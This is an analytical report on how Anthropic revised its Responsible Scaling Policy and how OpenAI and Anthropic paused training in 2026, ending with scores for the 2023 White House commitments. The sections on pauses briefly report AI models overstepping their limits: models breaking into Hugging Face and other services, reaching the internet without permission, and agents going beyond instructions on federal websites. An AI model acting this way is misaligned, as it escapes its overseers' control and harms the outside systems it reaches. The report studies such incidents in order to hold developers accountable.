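An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to delay. If Anthropic has a model the appendix covers, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay developing and releasing the model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It will also try to copy any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more, but will not necessarily delay to do so.

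Neither promise to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. Anthropic left this situation out deliberately, since it thinks pausing alone would do harm in that case. This is also the situation Anthropic is most likely to face.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. But Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep that promise.

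### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside reviews

In place of the pause, Anthropic offered more openness. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". Anthropic sets these goals and assesses its own results. It has met some of them, including one to build an internal method for finding ways around its classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company declared this goal complete on 6 October 2026, ahead of a deadline of 1 January 2027.

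Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the models it sells and the most dangerous ones it uses internally. In each report, it has to estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that does this in a structured way.

An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic gave its first report, from February 2026, to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, before a review was required. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report "adequately supports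 its conclusion" and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Under the old policy's terms, outsiders with access to private evidence could not contradict the company in public like this, though a bad review still does not require Anthropic to halt a model.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months. In April it added a sentence to the appendix saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Anthropic said this changed nothing of substance, because it had always been free to pause. The sentence sets no condition that would trigger a pause, so it does not restore the old promise.

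Later that month Anthropic gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that chooses most of its directors. In May Anthropic redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously a model only had to give an expert team significant help, but now it has to replace the world-leading specialists such a project needs. But the weapon now only has to be capable of a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be capable of one far worse.

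Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains the July changes, requires the company to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. Anthropic must now show the complete text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. It also changed its threshold for automated research, which it had already rewritten in April. The threshold is not met if overall AI progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

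### Had Anthropic really promised?

*Time* magazine reported that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied making "any kind of U-turn". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. But he granted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

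People believed the policy bound Anthropic partly because its employees said so. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka says Holden Karnofsky was more guarded.

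Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, largely accepts the criticism. He wrote that the first policy and statements about it by many employees, including him, had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also disclosed that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. During that year, people were still relying on the old text to decide whether to work for Anthropic or trust it.

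Anthropic's right to amend its policy does not settle whether it kept its promise to pause. Almost every safety framework includes such a right, and if it cancelled the promises in the framework, those promises would be meaningless. The emergency exception does not help Anthropic either, because the company said in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

### The case for dropping the pause

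Anthropic argues mainly that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. But the old exception already covered this, since Anthropic could have kept its promise until a rival actually crossed a threshold without safeguards, and then invoked the exception. Mowshowitz objects that the company is now willing to cross a threshold first, even if the added risk is not small. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. They still agree with Anthropic that the underlying problem is real, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

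Anthropic also argues that thresholds proved hard to measure. In its announcement of version 3.0, it explains that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either (Anthropic, 2026). It supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

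This is good evidence that the tests are poor, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop its promise. The company had handled doubt differently in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards without proof that they were necessary. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm, an effect he called "frog-boiling".

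Anthropic has a better argument about incentives. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't crossed one. Removing the requirement to pause should make the company assess risks more honestly, but its assessments would then have less effect on what it does.

Anthropic had also hoped that by the time its models became really dangerous, governments would be helping to contain them. Instead, it wrote, politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Anthropic needed their help because no company can provide some safeguards on its own. It cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

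Critics answer that political will does not arise by itself. I.M.J. McInnis, commenting on Karnofsky's post, complained that Amodei had disparaged the idea of a pause in many of his essays, and that Anthropic was now citing the lack of support for one. Williams and Freund think that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should lobby for it harder than Anthropic did. Governments had also taken some action, with California, New York and the European Union all beginning to require safety frameworks modelled partly on Anthropic's. And if no company can protect a sufficiently powerful model, that is the situation in which Anthropic had promised not to build one.

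Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position on regulation. In October 2026 it added to its roadmap a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

These arguments make a fair case against promising an unconditional pause, but they explain less well why Anthropic promised one, since competition, slow governments and imperfect tests were all foreseeable in 2023. Even most critics do not want the company to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to give it up, but that it should answer for breaking its word. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, then warmed to the new version because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept. Mowshowitz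 also thanks Anthropic for its honesty, but concludes more harshly that outsiders should treat everything in the new policy as a statement of intent.

Other companies' actions could test both views. Many copied Anthropic's framework, and Williams and Freund fear they will copy the retreat without adding the risk reports.

### The officer and the trust

An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, applies the policy, approves decisions to train or release models, interprets unclear passages and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk report is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve, so the people whom a strict rule would inconvenience can suggest relaxing it. Staff can complain about the officer to a director. About once a year an outside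 firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect and can remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust kept this power when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that there are five classes of share and that investors could buy only one.

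New shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to abandon a costly precaution, even though the company expected to keep about $117bn from the offering and a private sale alongside it (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). This protection is unusually strong against investors but weaker against the founders. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

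The trust has less direct power over the policy than over the board. Directors approve changes to the policy "in consultation with" the trustees, so the trustees had no formal veto over the removal of the pause. They could only have replaced the directors, a drastic response to an amendment. The trustees must approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks its rivals create anyway. Since April 2026 they can also demand an outside review of any report and must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, they had not demanded a review of the August report.

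Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a firmer legal footing because an attorney general can defend the committee's powers in court.

### The threshold met in November

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research, the most serious one left in the policy. The threshold can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, at twice that rate it would grow 81-fold, as much as it normally would in two years.

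Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some months. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

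The announcement came in an amendment to the documents for the share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive drafts. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the November draft, it said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend.

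Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag behind the research, but it makes the decision almost impossible to check. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. METR spent weeks with the company's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

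Under the 2025 versions of the policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to hold it back until they were ready. Under the current version the company has a list of plans:

- ambitious research projects on security
- central records of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by people or by other AI systems
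- systematic checks of its models' behaviour and inclinations
- risk reports on all of this, with an outside review

None of these requires a pause. The appendix on competitors might require one, because it covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no rival was close, and a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei announced the release pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He presented the company's measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wanted, and still called pausing AI development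 "both infeasible and undesirable".

The episode somewhat supports the argument about incentives. Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that a threshold had been met, at a time when doing so committed it to little. It might have been slower to make the declaration if that had required it to pause.

### Verdicts

The promise to pause counts as abandoned on 24 February 2026. "Revised" is also defensible, since Anthropic announced the change, explained it at length and still promises to delay in some circumstances. But the original promise was to stop if Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate, whatever anyone else was doing. The remaining promise applies only if rivals are either far behind or very careful. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so openly, before a model had forced it to decide whether to pause.

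While the promise was in force, Anthropic is not known to have faced a situation in which keeping it would have required a major sacrifice. The closest case involved the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. Anthropic removed that threshold soon after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that its models had reached it. Reaching it would first have required a written safety case, not an immediate pause, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic dropped the promise to avoid pausing.

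Anthropic has revised the policy as a whole. It has also revised the ASL-3 safeguards, which it introduced when the policy called for them and has promised to maintain, but on narrower security terms than it first set. The conditional delays in the appendix are untested. So is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is not known to have used its power over the board to make Anthropic keep a promise that executives wanted to change.

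## The training pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter in which it called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies refused. No leading company paused its training. Elon Musk, one of the many thousands who signed the letter, announced his own AI company within four months.

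Dario Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody then could say how to use the extra time. The models of that year could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to learning human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he now thinks extra time would be useful. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits his company, Anthropic, which spent those three years catching up with OpenAI.

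By the time Amodei wrote this, in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their training for a few weeks. These pauses were much smaller than the one the institute had asked for, and each company stopped alone.

### OpenAI stops reinforcement learning

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

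OpenAI immediately switched off the riskiest uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, wherever a model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution with tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring of models in training. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time of the disclosure, while OpenAI gathered more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended.

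The pause covered only one stage of training for one group of models. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Even so, Forlini described it as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the July incident, and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. It did not publish a test that its models or its security had to pass before RL could restart. For the largest run it named a condition, more evidence of alignment, without saying how much would be enough. Altman said the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment" in the meantime, according to Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*

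OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4m and $15m, which is very little for a company of its size. The new monitoring will cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing needed for any work it covers, so a test that takes 1,000 hours of chip time needs about 200 more for monitoring. Heath noted that this does not apply to everything OpenAI runs internally, but called it a substantial tax.

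Along with the monitoring, OpenAI set a rule for future pauses. It aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, those teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flagged it. This trigger is far more precise than anything OpenAI set for the pause itself, but only OpenAI can see whether its staff follow the rule.

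### The slowing of Astra

OpenAI had announced a separate slowdown on 7 August, a day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company halted only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Each activity could restart once it met them. On 18 August a significant number were still halted, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

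Unlike the year's other pauses, this slowdown had a trigger that the company had published beforehand. Axios reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. (Six months earlier, Anthropic had removed its own promise to pause.) OpenAI also acted 25 days before it confirmed the rating, although it could have waited for more tests. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

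Astra's release followed less than four weeks after the announcement. The delay to a flagship product was a genuine sacrifice, but a short one.

### Anthropic had paused too

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which models being tested had accessed outside systems without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another on 4 August. Anthropic first disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused some work because of the incidents.

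Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own hacking tests. It also paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. This was probably the more expensive step. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

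Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned some pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work, which is a clearer condition than OpenAI gave for restarting RL.

The disclosure was slightly awkward for Anthropic because, as Mills and Sabin noted, it had argued earlier in August that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. Gizmodo accused both companies of "paying lip service" to global rules while pressing on with development. Neither had stopped building frontier models, but moving 150 engineers was more than lip service, and Anthropic had done it before it told anyone.

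### What four leaders endorsed on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed slower development that day. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating slowdowns between laboratories and countries.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of models that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

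The four men endorsed something short of a pause. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to only one of his three steps, embedding outside evaluators. The other two were agreements, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, which no single company could deliver. Nobody promised to stop anything by a particular date, so only the promise about evaluators can be strictly checked against events.

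Anthropic kept that promise and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. It also went ahead with its initial public offering (IPO). In September, Karpf (2026) had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried about the race but "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*". Eleven weeks after the essay, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model.

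OpenAI stopped training again within two weeks because of a different incident. It then withheld one version of Astra and released the next in November.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Musk's SpaceX, which now develops AI models, is known to have paused any training between 12 September and early December. Musk has called for slower AI development twice in three and a half years, and none of his companies is known to have stopped either time.

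Governments did not provide the coordination Amodei wanted either. In late September President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September, models OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission again. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. It resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days if training stopped on the day of the incident, or six if it stopped on the day of the announcement.

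News reports differed on what triggered the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked it to several incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours earlier. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported a new escape the previous weekend and explained that OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The new escape is the more likely trigger, since the incidents on federal websites were already weeks or months old.

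OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Only OpenAI could judge whether it had met this condition. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed and other problems emerged.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security and cut frontier training off from the internet before restarting. A ban on internet access is much easier to verify than a feeling of confidence, at least for evaluators inside the company. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that RL and internal use of the most advanced models both resumed. The September pause therefore reached further than the summer one, because it stopped researchers from using their best models in their work as well as from training.

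OpenAI has not published the cost of the pause. During the pause, the company kept selling its existing models and held its annual developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers less than seven weeks after training restarted, so the pause can hardly have delayed the company by more than a week or two.

The September incident also showed that OpenAI had misjudged when it was safe to end its summer pause. The company had spent two weeks on security, decided it had done enough and restarted, and then its models got out again. It had not broken its word, but no outsider was in a position to correct its judgment.

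### What Anthropic put off in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several restrictions at once in his second essay on pacing. Four of them are easy to confuse:

- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused general releases of new advanced models.
- It delayed its own internal use of one model.
- It began a trial in which it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

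Only the postponed pretraining is a pause in training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. Several journalists conflated the measures. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, referred to a release, but the article described a delay to training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, covered the same postponement, but the page's summary also called it a delayed release. Eadicicco reported a different measure, the halt to general releases. A reader who saw only one of these stories could easily think that Anthropic was holding back a finished model for six weeks, when it had not yet begun to train that model.

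Pretraining comes months before a product, so a company that postpones it loses no sales that winter. But OpenAI's pauses in RL affected models much closer to release.

Amodei explained the postponement in a paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. (Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown.)

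Johnson quotes Anthropic as saying the pause could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition is weak in the same way as OpenAI's in September, because Anthropic will decide whether it is satisfied and "progress" could mean almost anything.

The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, with no date for their return. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, saw these transfers as a reason to treat the announcement as more than a delay. They may well slow the company's model development more than anything else it announced. A training run that starts six weeks late can still use everything the company has learned in the meantime,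 but a senior researcher working on security is not making the next model more capable.

### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. RogerDearnaley pointed out that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival.

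The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it would hold back dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated this using a model of how AI development speeds up, built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. He found that postponing the pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. That is one day for every two or three weeks of postponement.

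The estimate is low largely because Anthropic's research continues during the wait. Its staff can keep finding better ways to train models, so the run starting in January should produce a better model than it would have in November. The chips set aside for pretraining can also do other work.

Lifland rated the 14-day trial more highly. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period would have a larger effect because it would apply to each new model in turn, delaying its use in the research that produces its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half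 to five months.

These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of events that have not happened. But the comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than either number. The modest-sounding trial could matter more than the six-week delay that made the headlines, but Anthropic called the trial an experiment, so it can end it at any time.

Lifland welcomed the essay but wanted far more. He thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for an agreement with China, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei, who rejects a general pause, thinks careful companies can make the risk very small. They disagree about six weeks because they disagree about how close researchers are to being able to control much more capable AI. Six weeks is a useful contribution if researchers need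 a few more months, but makes little difference if they need a decade.

### Less flattering explanations

The companies may have had other reasons to stop. A company short of computing power would have to delay a large training run anyway, and could present the delay as caution. A commenter called Archimedes suggested under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done in any case.

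There is no good public evidence that a chip shortage caused any of these pauses, and some of the companies' actions fit that explanation badly. OpenAI chose to use an extra 20% of computing for monitoring, which would be odd if it had stopped training because it was short of chips. Anthropic took staff from its inference team, which makes trained models run efficiently, though a shortage would make those staff more valuable. Archimedes's version is harder to dismiss, because only someone who had seen Anthropic's training schedule before the announcement could say whether the run was really due to start in November.

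The share offering could have influenced Anthropic in either direction. In August, Heath asked what would make the company slow down with an enormous offering ahead, and imagined that the market would react strongly if a listed company announced a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic announced its postponement 11 days after its shares began trading, when bad news could no longer reduce the amount it raised. But the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that day, according to Nolan.

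That rise is weak evidence about how much Anthropic sacrificed. Investors may have thought the delay would lose the company little money, or that a safer Anthropic would face fewer lawsuits and keep more customers. They may also have been reacting to the rumours about encryption. And a company can give up part of its lead and still please its shareholders.

Another suspicion is that the companies slowed down to discourage lawmakers from forcing them to. Heather A. Cam, another commenter on the same post, noticed that six weeks would end at about the time Democrats take control of Congress in January. The companies could then cite the voluntary delay at hearings. Yet Amodei used the announcement to ask for laws that would restrict his company more than the delay does. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, as well as government power to block both releases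 and internal training runs. He also opposed letting a federal law prevent most stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on that point, although he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

After the September essay, Karpf (2026) raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nobody should leave an industry to police itself, even if its leaders are sincere. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposals would partly meet this objection, but only if Congress passes them. Until then, an evaluator who finds that Anthropic has restarted too early can do little more than report it.

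The sceptics' best evidence is the timing of the disclosures. OpenAI revealed its summer pause after it was over, and Anthropic revealed its own after most of the work had resumed. A company that announces a pause afterwards can describe any lull in its work as it likes. OpenAI also took 22 days to disclose that its September pause had ended, so for that period in October, anyone relying on its last public statement would have believed that its most advanced training was still paused.

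Late disclosure also counts against the idea that the summer pauses were publicity stunts, since a company that wanted publicity would have announced its pause on the first day. Another commenter, Jacob Young, argued that faking a public statement as plain as Amodei's in November would be dangerous because an employee would probably expose it. This is plausible at a company from which researchers have resigned in protest, though the argument would not hold if only a few people knew the original schedule.

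The evidence that a company gave something up is strongest for OpenAI's slowing of Astra, which delayed a product, and for Anthropic's transfers of staff. It is weakest for the postponed pretraining, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company would otherwise have done. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts because events force it to. OpenAI's pauses were mostly forced, since they followed incidents. Nothing visible forced Anthropic's November delay, which would make it more impressive than OpenAI's pauses if outsiders could confirm that it was a delay at all.

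### Verdicts, and what to check in January

| Pause | Length | When the public learned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models, summer | Two weeks | After it ended | Ended on its own terms |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short on security | Less than four weeks until release | The day after the decision | Ended on its own terms |
| Anthropic: riskier RL environments, summer | Several weeks for most | After most had resumed | Ended on its own terms, except for environments still paused in August |
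| OpenAI: RL and internal use of its top models, September | 6 to 11 days | Within five days of the incident; the end, 22 days late | Ended on its own terms |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | 30 November | Unfinished |

The verdict means most for Astra, because OpenAI had already published the rule that triggered the slowdown and had to satisfy its own security requirements to end it. It means least for the summer RL pauses, because the public learned the terms only after the companies had met them. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI honoured its September condition, but it Wrote the condition itself and judged whether it had met it. It is unclear whether OpenAI's large RL run, which was on hold in August, had started by December, so there is no verdict on that part of the summer pause.

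Anthropic's delay was five days old on 5 December 2026, counting from the announcement. Several things should become clearer in January 2027:

- whether pretraining starts, and whether METR or another embedded evaluator confirms that it did not start earlier
- what Anthropic publishes about the improvements in security and alignment that it wanted the time for
- whether general releases resume, and under what conditions
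- whether the staff who moved to safety work are still there
- whether Anthropic has applied the 14-day wait to a model, with dates that an evaluator can check

If pretraining starts in January and Anthropic shows what it improved, the delay will have met its stated terms. If the run is found to have begun in December, Anthropic will have abandoned the delay. An extension would be the most informative result, because it would mean Anthropic had found its progress insufficient and chosen to give up more of its lead.

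## Industry-wide pledges and how many were kept

In most of the earlier cases, a company made its promise alone and chose its own wording. Governments have twice persuaded a large group of companies to promise the same things, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A common text lets researchers compare the companies.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

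Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from a phrase in the commitments. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point for each question if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

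| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark audio and images made by AI so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
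| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges, such as climate change | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |

The researchers accepted as evidence only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks and press reports, so each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

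The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, one point ahead of Anthropic. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. None earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

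The high score for marking AI content is partly inflated, because half the companies did not make audio or image models and received full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the finding that companies did best on marking content and worst on protecting model weights, but the result on weights is more informative.

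OpenAI's score for protecting its model weights shows how the scoring works. The researchers divided the commitment into three questions. OpenAI earned one point for keeping weights in a secure environment, because it had publicly described one, and another for limiting access to people whose jobs required it. It earned no point for a programme to detect insider threats, because the researchers found no public evidence of one, so it scored 67%. Anthropic also scored 67%, but it earned a point for its insider threat programme and not for limiting access.

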